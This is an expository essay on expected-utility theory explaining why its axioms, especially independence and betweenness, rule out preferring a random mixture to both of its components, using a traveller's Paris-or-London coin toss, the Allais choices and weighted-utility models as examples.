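# Why expected-utility theory never ranks a random mixture above both of its components

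## What does it mean to prefer a mixture to both of its parts?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Economists, philosophers and game theorists use it to rank options whose results depend on chance. They score each possible result, weight each score by its probability, and rank the options by their weighted averages. Suppose a traveller can choose a free week in Paris, a free week in London, or a coin toss between the two. She may prefer one city or be indifferent between them, but if she maximises expected utility, she never ranks the toss above both cities.

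The philosopher Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that almost everyone has at some time tossed a coin to choose a dish in a restaurant, a book or even a job. Whether this conflicts with expected-utility theory depends on exactly what the person tossing the coin prefers to what, so the definitions matter more here than usual.

### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

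An *outcome* is a final result, described in all the detail the agent cares about. If the traveller cares about the weather, "a week in Paris" is too vague to be an outcome, and "a wet week in Paris" comes closer. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. A guaranteed week in Paris is also a lottery, because it gives Paris with probability one, so a single ranking can cover both sure things and gambles.

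For any two lotteries A and B and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the *mixture* pA + (1-p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B are its *components*. The traveller's fair coin is the mixture ½ Paris + ½ London. The plus sign is only shorthand, since she will get one city and not both.

The coin must also be uncorrelated with whatever else determines how the choice turns out, as Zollman requires. Following a coin that landed heads exactly when Paris was going to be sunny could easily be better than choosing either city outright, but only because the coin would forecast the weather.

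The components of a mixture can themselves be lotteries. Suppose heads means Paris and tails means a second toss between Paris and London. The traveller then has a ¾ chance of Paris and a ¼ chance of London. *Reduction* is the assumption that this two-stage lottery is equivalent, for her, to a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) states the same idea as a principle about preference, that only the probability distribution over outcomes should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists reduction as a technical assumption behind the main theorem. But it does restrict preferences. A traveller who enjoys the suspense of a second toss violates it if the descriptions of her outcomes leave out the suspense.

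A ≻ B means that the agent ranks A strictly above B (*strict preference*), and A ~ B means that she ranks them equal (*indifference*). The Stanford Encyclopedia defines both using one weaker relation, "at least as good as". She strictly prefers A if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and she is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. Indifference is therefore a definite ranking, unlike being unable to compare the options. One rough test is to add a small bonus to one option. If a free breakfast in Paris settles the traveller's choice at once, she was probably indifferent. If she is still just as undecided, she probably had no ranking of the two cities.

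With these terms the disputed attitude has an exact form. An agent has a *preference for randomisation* if, for some A, B and p,

pA + (1-p)B ≻ A and pA + (1-p)B ≻ B.

The mixture must be preferred to each of its parts, not just to one of them. A traveller who prefers Paris to London will naturally rank a coin toss between them above London, because the toss gives her some chance of Paris. It would be strange, however, for a traveller to turn down a guaranteed week in either city in order to have the coin decide. Her preference applies before the coin lands, or *ex ante* in economists' terms. Afterwards, *ex post*, she has a ticket to one of the two cities.

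### The four axioms and what they yield

The economist Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, traces averaging to Pascal and Fermat, who valued a gamble at its average money payoff. In 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli described a game that exposed a problem with this rule. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, doubling with each further toss. The average payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed averaging the *utility* of the money instead, with each extra dollar worth a little less than the one before. Machina calculates that, on one such scale, a person with $50,000 should value the game at about $9.

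That fixed the example but did not explain why anyone should average utilities. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this question by deriving the averaging from conditions on a person's preferences. The usual modern version has four conditions. To illustrate them, we can add a third possible outcome for the traveller, staying at home. She prefers Paris to London and London to home.

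- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. The traveller must have a verdict on London against a 60% chance of Paris with home otherwise, and "I can't say" is not among the permitted answers.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Since she ranks Paris above London and London above home, she ranks Paris above home.
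- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. There is some chance of Paris, with home as the alternative, that she would accept as an even swap for London.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1-p)C ≻ pB + (1-p)C, for every lottery C and every p above 0 and below 1. Since she prefers Paris to London, she prefers an 80% chance of Paris to an 80% chance of London when the other 20% brings the same thing in both cases.

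Each of these can be disputed. Many philosophers deny that rationality demands completeness; the Stanford Encyclopedia's example is comparing two more people becoming literate with two more people living to sixty. Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is death, since many people say they would not accept any chance of dying, however small, for $10. The entry's reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note.

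Independence is the most important axiom, though it was not on von Neumann and Morgenstern's original list. The HET Website's *The Early Debates*, part of an online history of economic thought, credits it to Jacob Marschak in 1950 and, independently, to Paul Samuelson in 1952. Edmond Malinvaud then showed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms already implied it. Machina uses a coin toss to present the usual argument for it. Suppose tails will bring C whatever you do, and you must say before the toss whether you want A or B if the coin lands heads. Your answer matters only if it lands heads, and in that case you are choosing between A and B, so you should answer as you would have without the coin.

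Suppose the common 20% prize is a book of vouchers for London theatres. The vouchers go well with a trip to London, but they should not make the London lottery more attractive to the traveller, because she would receive them instead of the ticket, never along with it. The HET Website gives a harder case, in which the 20% prize is a film about Paris. She may be too disappointed to enjoy the film if she has just missed a trip to Paris, but enjoy it if she has only missed one to London, and that difference could reverse her choice between the two lotteries. One possible answer is to define the film with disappointment and the film without it as separate outcomes if she cares about the disappointment. The two lotteries then no longer have a common part, so the axiom does not apply.

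What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is an equivalence. For a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that she always ranks lotteries by

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the outcomes of lottery L and the p's their probabilities. This is the *expected utility* of L. The agent need not do the sum, or have any such numbers in her head. It is enough that her preferences fit the formula.

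The numbers come from the even swaps that continuity guarantees. Let u(home) = 0 and u(Paris) = 1, and suppose the traveller would exchange London for a lottery with a ¾ chance of Paris and a ¼ chance of home, but would not accept a smaller chance of Paris. Then u(London) = ¾. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If home were 1 and Paris 5, London would be 4, and the ranking of lotteries would not change. This is why utility is called unique up to positive linear transformation. On the first scale, the coin toss between the two cities has a utility of ½(1) + ½(¾) = 0.875, which is more than London and less than Paris.

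### Indifference, gambling and compromise

An expected-utility maximiser can do several things that resemble preferring a mixture to both of its components.

An expected-utility maximizer may toss a coin between two options when she is indifferent between them. Zollman's example is an air traveller choosing between a fast itinerary with a very tight connection and a slow one with time to spare. If the chance of a delay is 0.2, and the fast trip has a utility of 1 if all goes well and 0 if she misses the connection, its expected utility is 0.8. If the slow itinerary also comes to exactly 0.8, so does every coin toss between them, fair or biased, and she may pick any. If the slow one comes to 0.79, every toss is worse than booking the fast one. She may therefore toss a coin when the options are tied, but she never has a reason to. The coin doesn't break the tie either, since she began with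 two equally good options and now has infinitely many, one for each possible bias of the coin. People have long disagreed about how often such ties occur. Montaigne thought that some difference, however slight, always draws us one way, and Zollman notes that others reject this.

She can also love gambling with money. Suppose her utilities for £0, £50 and £100 are 0, 0.3 and 1. An even chance of £0 or £100 has an expected utility of 0.5, so she prefers it to a sure £50, although the average payoff is the same. Machina explains such tastes by the shape of the utility function. The agent seeks risk where each extra pound adds more utility than the last, as it does here, and avoids risk where each adds less. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued in 1948 that a function in which each extra pound adds less utility than the last at low wealth, but more at high wealth, could explain why some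 people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. None of these tastes is a preference for randomisation. The gamble's components are £0 and £100, not the sure £50, and she would still rather have £100 than the gamble.

A compromise, unlike a mixture, can be better than both of its parts. Suppose the traveller can spend half the week in each city. She may well prefer that to a whole week in either, if she tires of museums after a few days or has friends in both places. Her utilities could then be 1 for Paris, ¾ for London and 1.2 for the split week. In ordinary speech the split week is also "mixed", but Zollman separates the two senses. A compromise combines some features of each option in a single result, while a mixture only makes each option probable. The split week is a new outcome, and its utility can't be calculated from the other two. The coin toss adds no new outcome, because she still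 spends the whole week in either Paris or London. Much of the intuitive appeal of mixing seems to come from compromises, such as balanced diets and varied holidays, where people do get some of each.

### Lotteries as points in a triangle

These relations are easier to see in a diagram due to Marschak, a triangle with a right angle at the bottom left. The distance along the bottom is the probability of the worst outcome, home, and the height is the probability of the best, Paris. London has the remaining probability. Each lottery over the three outcomes is a single point. The corners are the sure outcomes, with London at the right angle, home at the bottom right and Paris at the top. A point elsewhere on an edge is a lottery over two outcomes, and a point inside the triangle gives all three some chance.

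A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them, and p determines its position. With p = 0.9, the mixture is nine-tenths of the way from B to A. The coin toss between Paris and London is halfway up the left side. The split week does not appear in the triangle because it is a fourth outcome, which would need its own corner.

*Indifference lines* join lotteries that the traveller ranks equal. For an expected-utility maximiser, these lines are straight and parallel, with better lotteries up and to the left. They are straight because the formula multiplies each probability only by a utility, and parallel because the same utilities apply all over the triangle. Their slope is the utility gap between the middle and worst outcomes divided by the gap between the best and middle ones. For the traveller that is ¾ divided by ¼, or 3. The line through the London corner climbs three units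 for each unit across and meets the long side at the lottery with a ¾ chance of Paris and a ¼ chance of home, which is the one she would swap for London. As Machina observes, the slope of one such line is enough to reconstruct her whole ranking.

Someone who prefers a mixture of A and B to both of them ranks some point on the straight line from A to B above both ends. This can't happen when indifference lines are straight and parallel, because preference then rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level along the whole path from A to B. The indifference lines must bend, so that two lotteries can lie on the same curve while the segment between them passes through lotteries she prefers to either. The HET Website shows such a curve to illustrate what independence excludes.

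## How do the axioms rule it out?

### From the formula

For an agent whose preferences fit the expected-utility formula, the proof is short. Suppose an outcome x has probability a in lottery A and probability b in lottery B. The mixture pA + (1-p)B gives x with probability pa + (1-p)b, so x contributes [pa + (1-p)b]u(x) to the mixture's expected utility. That is p times its contribution to A plus 1-p times its contribution to B. Adding up over all the outcomes gives

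EU(pA + (1-p)B) = pEU(A) + (1-p)EU(B).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers, and such an average can't be larger than both of them. If EU(A) = 10 and EU(B) = 6, the results are:

| Chance of A | Expected utility of the mixture | Shortfall from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.96 | 0.04 |

The shortfall is 4(1-p), the gap between the two utilities times the chance of getting the worse lottery. It shrinks as p approaches 1 but reaches zero only at p = 1, when B has no chance and the lottery is no longer a mixture. If both lotteries have a utility of 10, the mixture's utility is 10p + 10(1-p) = 10 for any p, so the agent neither gains nor loses by mixing them.

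This proof starts from the formula, which an agent's preferences fit only if they satisfy all four axioms. Someone who denies that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of lotteries could therefore reject both the formula and the proof. A second proof starts from the independence axiom, so they couldn't reject it on the same grounds.

### From independence

Let M be the mixture pA + (1-p)B, and suppose that the agent prefers it to both of its components, so that M ≻ A and M ≻ B. Then

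M = pM + (1-p)M ≻ pA + (1-p)M ≻ pA + (1-p)B = M.

1. A lottery that gives M with probability p, and M otherwise, is just M.
2. Since M ≻ A, replacing the first M with A makes the lottery worse. This is the independence axiom, with M as the common part.
3. Since M ≻ B, replacing the remaining M with B makes it worse again. This is the same axiom, now with A as the common part and 1-p as the probability of the part that changes.
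4. What remains is pA + (1-p)B, which is M by definition.

Strict preference is transitive, so M ≻ M. But nothing is strictly better than itself, so the agent can't strictly prefer the mixture M to both of its components.

Suppose the traveller would rather toss a fair coin between Paris and London than go to either for certain. Suppose also that she tosses another fair coin first, but it makes no difference because heads and tails both lead to the Paris-or-London toss. Now replace what follows heads with a ticket to Paris. She considers this worse, and it gives her a ¾ chance of Paris and a ¼ chance of London. Then replace what follows tails with a ticket to London, which she also considers worse. After two changes for the worse, she has Paris on heads and London on tails, which is the same fair toss she started with.

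Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, uses the same contradiction in reverse, showing that a mixture of two equally good lotteries can't be worse than both. If A ≻ B, the argument is even shorter, because it needs only one replacement on each side:

A = pA + (1-p)A ≻ pA + (1-p)B ≻ pB + (1-p)B = B.

The mixture therefore ranks strictly between its components. The longer chain is needed when the agent ranks A and B equally or has no ranking between them.

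### What the second proof uses

The longer chain uses independence, reduction, the transitivity of strict preference, and the fact that nothing is strictly preferred to itself. It does not use completeness, so a traveller who cannot compare Paris with London still can't rank the toss above both, as long as the preferences she has satisfy the other conditions.

The argument does not use continuity either. Bauch (2025), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, uses similar replacements to prove, without continuity, that a mixture of equally good lotteries is as good as they are and that any other mixture ranks between its components. A traveller might look first at the chance of being stuck at home and compare Paris with London only when that chance is the same in both lotteries. No utilities fit her preferences, because she would not accept even a tiny risk of staying home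 to exchange London for Paris. But her preferences satisfy independence, so she never prefers a mixture to both of its components.

Independence has to be strict, however. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, distinguishes several versions of the axiom. In the weakest, if A ≻ B, then mixing both with the same C must not reverse the preference, though it may produce a tie. A traveller who wants only some uncertainty, however slight, can satisfy this version and still prefer a mixture to both of its components. Suppose she ranks all tosses between Paris and London equally, whatever the coin's bias, and ranks them above a guaranteed week in either city. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and replacing a sure city with a toss inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse for her, so she satisfies the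 weak version. But she prefers a fair toss to Paris, and the strict version therefore requires her to keep that preference when each is mixed half and half with London. She doesn't, because both mixtures are tosses between the two cities and she ranks all such tosses equally.

### The role of reduction

The derivation uses reduction at the first equals sign, where a lottery over M and M becomes M. In Fishburn's treatment this step is simple arithmetic, because he defines a mixture as a single list of probabilities that averages the lists of its components. A lottery therefore has final probabilities but no stages. The proof from the formula relies on the same assumption when it assigns x the single probability pa + (1-p)b.

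Without reduction, the traveller's preferences no longer contradict each other, but they are odd. Suppose she treats a two-stage lottery as different from a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, but still thinks a lottery gets worse whenever one of its branches gets worse. The two replacements then show that she prefers a preliminary coin toss followed by the real toss to the real toss alone. By the same reasoning, she prefers two preliminary tosses to one, three to two, and so on without limit, even though none of them affects where she goes.

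Von Neumann and Morgenstern were aware that some people may enjoy suspense. One of their axioms allows an agent to collapse two successive mixings into one, and they thought it came closer than the others to excluding a pleasure in gambling for its own sake. They kept it because they thought a theory of that pleasure would require a more refined psychology than economists then had.

### More than two components

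The same replacements work for any finite number of components. Suppose the traveller adds Rome and rolls a die, with two faces for each city, and suppose she prefers the roll, M, to each of the three cities. Then

If someone strictly preferred M, a lottery with equal chances of Paris, London and Rome, to each of the three cities, the axioms would lead to a contradiction. By the independence axiom, replacing one part of a mixture with something worse makes the whole mixture worse. M is equivalent to an equal mixture of three copies of itself, so we can replace the copies with the cities one at a time:
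M = ⅓M + ⅓M + ⅓M
≻ ⅓Paris + ⅓M + ⅓M
≻ ⅓Paris + ⅓London + ⅓M
≻ ⅓Paris + ⅓London + ⅓Rome = M.
By transitivity, M would be strictly preferred to itself, which is impossible.

The independence axiom applies to lotteries that differ in only one part. In each line, the two unchanged components form a single lottery with a total probability of ⅔, so the axiom applies as before. With n components there are n replacements, and the probabilities can be unequal as long as none is zero.

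Using the two-component result twice requires completeness, which replacing the components one at a time does not. Suppose we treat the die as a mixture of Paris with a coin toss between London and Rome. By the two-component result, M can't be better than both Paris and the coin toss. Since M is better than Paris, it is not better than the coin toss. The next step requires the coin toss to be at least as good as M, which follows only if the traveller can compare them. With infinitely many components, the one-at-a-time replacements never end, so that case needs further assumptions.

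### Why the intuition is not a proof

The idea behind both proofs is that a coin toss between Paris and London can only give the traveller Paris or London. If she prefers Paris, heads gives her what she could have had anyway and tails gives her something worse. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) quotes a 1950 letter to Samuelson in which the statistician Leonard Savage made the general point. He wrote that any sane person would prefer option A to option B if B's result is never preferred to A's, and A's result is preferred in some possible event.

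The intuition assumes that what might have happened does not affect the worth of what did, so Paris after a coin toss is worth the same as Paris chosen outright. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that this holds because the two alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive and so can't complement each other. For example, the traveller would get the theatre vouchers only if she didn't get her ticket.

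Mutual exclusiveness means that the agent won't have both things, but she may still think about the one she missed, as in the case of the film about Paris. A coin toss can also make its results better. Suppose the traveller is prone to regret, and whichever city she chooses, she spends the week wondering about the other. If a coin decides, she has no choice to regret and enjoys herself in either city. She therefore has a good reason to prefer the toss to choosing either city, even though the toss can only send her to Paris or London. Objections from fairness have the same structure.

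Neither proof shows that she is making a mistake. If regret matters to her, it belongs in the description of her outcomes. The toss is then a mixture of two weeks without regret, and she could not have had either of them by choosing. If she insists that the outcomes are the same and still prefers the toss, she violates independence. The axiom makes explicit an assumption that the intuition takes for granted, so anyone who wants to reject the conclusion can see which assumption they have to deny.

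### The original axioms and the naming of independence

In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that a mixture never ranks above both of its components. Their axiom 3:B:a states that if v is better than u, any mixture of the two is better than u, and 3:B:b states that if v is worse than u, any mixture is worse than u. Together, the axioms place every mixture of two unequal alternatives strictly between them. They defended this property, called betweenness, by the argument from mutual exclusiveness.

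Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, describe the confusion that arose because independence was missing from the list of axioms. Betweenness is weaker than independence. In Marschak's triangle, betweenness makes the indifference lines straight, but only independence makes them parallel, as expected utility requires. Yet the theorem was correct, so its assumptions had to include independence in some form.

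Independence came in through the meaning of u and v in 3:B:a and 3:B:b. These letters stand for what von Neumann and Morgenstern called utilities, and each utility corresponds to a whole class of lotteries that the agent ranks equal, not to a single lottery. Mixing two classes makes sense only if it doesn't matter which member of each goes into the mixture. For instance, the traveller ranks London equal to a ¾ chance of Paris with home otherwise. If she puts that gamble in place of London in her coin toss between Paris and London, she gets a ⅞ chance of Paris and a ⅛ chance of home. Mixing the classes therefore assumes that she ranks this equal to the original toss, which is independence stated for indifference instead of strict preference.

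Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the step to the addition of masses. If two objects are joined and one is replaced by another of equal mass, the total mass stays the same. Fishburn and Wakker point out that physicists established this by experiment and nobody disputes it, while people often violate the corresponding principle for lotteries. According to Fishburn, the terse style of the original axioms made the step harder to follow. Von Neumann and Morgenstern switched from lotteries to classes without warning, and their proof did not appear until the second edition, in 1947.

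Norman Dalkey explained in 1949 how the original axioms contained independence, but few people noticed. Several of his colleagues had meanwhile reached the condition by seeing that anyone who maximises expected utility must satisfy it. Jacob Marschak and John Nash both published it in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, Nash as one assumption in his paper on bargaining. Neither claimed to have invented it, and Fishburn and Wakker infer that it was already common knowledge in Marschak's circle.

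Marschak (1951), in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, called it the rule of substitution between indifferent prospects. He showed that, given three milder postulates, the rule is equivalent to maximising expected utility, for which "moral expectation" is an old name. He wrote that people should maximise expected utility in the same sense that a builder should calculate a floor's area by multiplying its length by its width, not by adding them. Whether builders actually do so is a question for psychology.

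Samuelson took more persuading, and Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, describes him as a severe critic of the theory at first. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* reports that when Friedman and Savage used it to explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets, he replied that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal". Friedman and Savage had also claimed in 1948 that conditions like 3:B:a and 3:B:b were enough for expected utility. This was wrong, and in their letters of 1950 Samuelson convinced Savage that the theory needed independence in full.

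Savage in turn convinced Samuelson that independence was a reasonable demand, but accounts differ on how. *Samuelson & Expected Utility*, which draws on Moscati's article, credits the sentence about the sane person's preference. Fishburn and Wakker say that Savage first persuaded Samuelson with an argument about betting, and that Samuelson found a better reason that summer. Samuelson wrote in 1952 that he had changed his mind after much brooding over the words "mutually exclusive". The accounts are compatible if more than one thing persuaded him.

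Samuelson proposed the name "strong independence" for the axiom, and many economists thought he had invented it because of his 1952 paper. According to the HET Website, he discovered it independently of Marschak, but he later recalled that Marschak had been the first to point it out to him. By 1952 Savage had turned the axiom into his *sure-thing principle*, which does not require known probabilities. He illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and also if the Democrats won, and who should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

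Malinvaud published the explanation of the missing axiom in the same year. In the preface to their 1953 third edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that their choice of operations had already covered the axiom's substance. Marschak and Nash had stated the condition for indifference. The replacement argument depends on the version for strict preference, which became standard after Jensen used it in his 1967 proof of the theorem.

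## How much of expected-utility theory does the result need?

Independence applies to every lottery C, including those unrelated to the choice at hand. The replacement argument for two components used it only on A, B and their mixture M. An agent could therefore violate independence in many other places and still never prefer a mixture to both of its components.

### From independence down to the result

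Betweenness, which von Neumann and Morgenstern stated in their original axioms, is enough on its own. The full axiom also requires every mixture of two equally good lotteries to be as good as they are. Segal (2023) points out in *∀ or ∃ ?* that independence implies betweenness, but not vice versa.

*Quasi-convexity* is weaker still. Preferences are quasi-convex if a mixture is never strictly better than both of its components, which is the result itself stated as a condition on preferences. Betweenness implies quasi-convexity, since a mixture that ranks between A and B, or equal to both, can't be better than both.

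Betweenness requires straight indifference lines in Marschak's triangle, but their slopes can differ as long as no two lines cross inside the triangle. Quasi-convexity also allows curved lines, provided they bulge towards the better lotteries at the upper left, so that the straight segment between two points on a curve passes through worse lotteries. If the curves bulge the other way, the segment passes through better ones. Such preferences are *quasi-concave*, meaning that a mixture is never strictly worse than both components, and they allow a preference for randomisation.

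Quasi-convex preferences that violate betweenness are ordinary. Suppose the traveller likes Paris and London equally but has to pack before a coin toss decides where she goes. A week in either city is worth 1 with the right clothes and 0.6 with the wrong ones. She gets 1 if she knows her destination but only 0.8 on average from a fair toss, whichever way she packs, so she ranks the toss below both cities. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, notes that whenever an expected-utility maximiser must act before she learns the result, her preferences over the lotteries she faces are quasi-convex. This is because the plan she makes for a mixture can't give her a better result in either component than the plan she would make for that component alone.

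Betweenness rules out both kinds of curve. Dekel wanted this because the standard proof that games have equilibria needs quasi-concavity, while consistent planning over time needs quasi-convexity. Betweenness is slightly stronger than quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity together. Someone who judges a lottery only by its worst possible outcome never ranks a mixture above both components or below both. But she thinks a 99% chance of Paris and a 1% chance of staying home is no better than staying home for certain, and betweenness requires it to be strictly better.

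If small changes in probability never make an agent's ranking jump, a preference for randomisation can't be confined to one mixture. Suppose she ranks A and B equally but prefers some mixture M to both. Let A' be the first lottery on the line from M to A that is only as good as A, and let B' be the first on the line from M to B that is only as good as B. She ranks A' and B' equally, and she prefers every mixture of them to both. Segal uses this argument to show that, given this continuity and a preference for shifting probability towards better outcomes, betweenness follows from a condition that looks much weaker: every pair of equally good lotteries has at least one mixture that is as good as they are.

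### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate expected-utility theory. In Segal's version, the first choice is between 1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise. People commonly take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second.

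No utilities fit this pattern. Preferring the sure million means that

u(1m) > 0.1u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0), or 0.11u(1m) > 0.1u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring the 10% chance of 5 million to the 11% chance of 1 million means that

0.1u(5m) + 0.9u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0), or 0.1u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m).

These contradict each other whatever the numbers are.

The axiom at fault is independence. Let F be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. In each of Allais's two choices, the chooser decides whether to have an 11% chance of getting F or an 11% chance of getting a sure million. The choices differ only in what happens the other 89% of the time, which is 1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Within each choice, this 89% outcome is the same for both options, so by independence it should not affect which one the chooser prefers. Segal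 suggests that people may fear the remorse of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million. He also reports that Savage used his own sure-thing principle to persuade himself to abandon the Allais pattern.

But nobody who chooses this way has to prefer a mixture to both of its components. *Weighted utility*, which Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon introduced in 1979, produces the Allais pattern and satisfies betweenness. Each outcome x has a utility u(x) and also a positive weight w(x), and the value of a lottery L is

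V(L) = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

If all the weights are equal, they cancel, leaving expected utility. Suppose instead that winning nothing has a weight of 2, while winning 1 million or 5 million has a weight of 1, and let u(0) = 0, u(1m) = 0.87 and u(5m) = 1. In the first Allais lottery, the 1% chance of winning nothing then counts as 2%, and the lottery's value is 0.8743/1.01, or about 0.866.

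| Lottery | Expected utility | Weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million for certain | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| 10% 5 million, 89% 1 million, 1% nothing | 0.874 | 0.866 |
| 11% 1 million, 89% nothing | 0.0957 | 0.0506 |
| 10% 5 million, 90% nothing | 0.1000 | 0.0526 |

With these utilities, an expected-utility maximiser would choose the option with the 5 million prize in both choices. The extra weight on winning nothing reverses the first choice but not the second.

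To see why a mixture still can't beat both components, write W(A) for the bottom line of the formula, the average weight of lottery A. Then

V(pA + (1-p)B) = [pW(A)V(A) + (1-p)W(B)V(B)] / [pW(A) + (1-p)W(B)]
= qV(A) + (1-q)V(B), where q = pW(A) / [pW(A) + (1-p)W(B)].

Since the weights are positive, q lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the mixture's value is still an average of the two components' values, though usually not in the proportions p and 1-p.

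Those shifted proportions explain the Allais pattern. F is worth 0.833, less than the sure million's 0.870, but it has an average weight of 12/11 because it contains some chance of nothing. When the other 89% is a sure million, F's extra weight lowers the average. When the other 89% is nothing, which is worth 0, the extra weight raises the average enough to make up for F's lower value. Yet every one of these mixtures has a value between those of its components. The lottery worth 0.866, for instance, mixes F (0.833) with the sure million (0.870).

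The triangle also shows this. With the chance of nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of 5 million on the vertical axis, the four Allais lotteries form a parallelogram, as EconPort (2006), an online teaching resource for experimental economics, describes. In each choice, the lottery with the chance of 5 million lies one unit across and ten units up from its alternative. The safer lottery is therefore preferred if the indifference lines have a slope steeper than 10, and the riskier one if they are flatter. If the lines are parallel, the preference must be for the safer lottery in both choices or the riskier lottery in both. With the weights above, the line through the sure million has a slope of 13.4, and the line through the 11% chance of 1 million has a slope of 7.1. Economists call this difference in slopes *fanning out*.

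If these lines are extended beyond the triangle, they all meet at one point, where the chance of nothing would be -1 and the chance of 5 million about -13.4. Lines that crossed at a real lottery would violate transitivity, but no lottery has negative probabilities, so this crossing does no harm. The HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* makes this point in defence of the theory. Lin's *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) states that, with three outcomes, the meeting point and the direction in which preference increases around it are enough to describe any weighted-utility preference that is not plain expected utility.

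### A separate utility function for each indifference line

Betweenness doesn't require indifference lines to meet at a common point, and Fishburn gives an example of a reasonable person whose lines might not. She is indifferent between nothing and an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000. To her, an even chance of winning $2,000 or nothing is also as good as an 80% chance of winning $2,000 and a 20% chance of losing $1,000. Weighted utility then implies that an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing must be as good as an 80% chance of losing $1,000 and a 20% chance of winning $2,000. If she is instead indifferent when those last two chances are 70% and 30%, she violates weighted utility. But she can still satisfy betweenness, because her three indifference lines are straight and don't cross inside the triangle.

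Fishburn, Chew and Dekel each developed theories in the 1980s that drop the common meeting point. Dekel's version assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, that there is a best and a worst outcome, and that betweenness and suitable continuity and monotonicity conditions hold. He explains his formula with a construction. In the triangle, it amounts to choosing one indifference line, ignoring the others, and filling the triangle with lines parallel to it. These parallel lines are the indifference lines of an expected-utility maximiser, so they correspond to a utility function, which we can scale to give the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. Repeating this for every original indifference line gives a family of utility functions.

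Each line can be labelled by a number v, where a chance v of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, lies on that line. Write u(x, v) for the utility of outcome x according to line v. The value of a lottery is then the one number v that solves

p₁u(x₁, v) + p₂u(x₂, v) + … + pₙu(xₙ, v) = v.

This is called an *implicit* representation because v appears on both sides of the equation. The utilities used to evaluate a lottery depend on the lottery's own value, v, and only one value of v makes the two sides equal.

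The Allais chooser above can be described this way, with a utility for 1 million of 0.93 on the line through the sure million and 0.88 on the line through the 11% chance of 1 million. In both choices, the safer lottery has the higher expected utility if the utility of 1 million is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and the lower if it is below. She in effect maximises expected utility in each choice, but with different utilities.

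The proof from the formula now works on one line at a time. If M is any mixture of A and B, then under the utilities for M's own line, M's expected utility is an average of A's and B's, so A or B must have an expected utility at least as high as M's. That component lies on M's line or on the better side of it, so M is not better than both.

*A Simple Proof of the Representation Theorem for Betweenness Preferences* (Akita, 2024) gives a shorter proof of Dekel's theorem, using the fact that a flat boundary can separate the lotteries better than M from those worse than M. It also shows that when preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, the half of betweenness that covers equally good lotteries follows from the half that covers strict preference. If A ~ B and B is made slightly worse, the mixture must rank strictly between A and the worsened B. As the worsening shrinks to zero, the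 worsened B becomes as good as A, so the mixture must be as good as both.

Besides weighted utility, *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) lists Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion in this family. Gul's theory gives more weight to results worth less than the lottery than to results worth more. Other well-known rivals of expected utility drop betweenness as well as independence, and some of them permit a preference for randomisation.

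### Gaps and cycles in the ranking

Dekel kept completeness and transitivity, but the result can hold without either. Suppose the traveller cares about food and theatre but can't say how much of one would make up for a loss of the other. She ranks one lottery above another only if it gives her more of both on average. Paris scores 1 for food and 0 for theatre, and London scores 0 for food and 1 for theatre, so she can't rank them. These preferences are incomplete but satisfy independence.

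A fair toss between the two cities scores ½ for both food and theatre. It scores lower than Paris on food and higher on theatre, and the reverse is true for London, so she can't compare the toss with either city. She may toss the coin, since neither city is better than the toss. But she may equally well go to Paris without tossing it, and the toss isn't a better option than either city.

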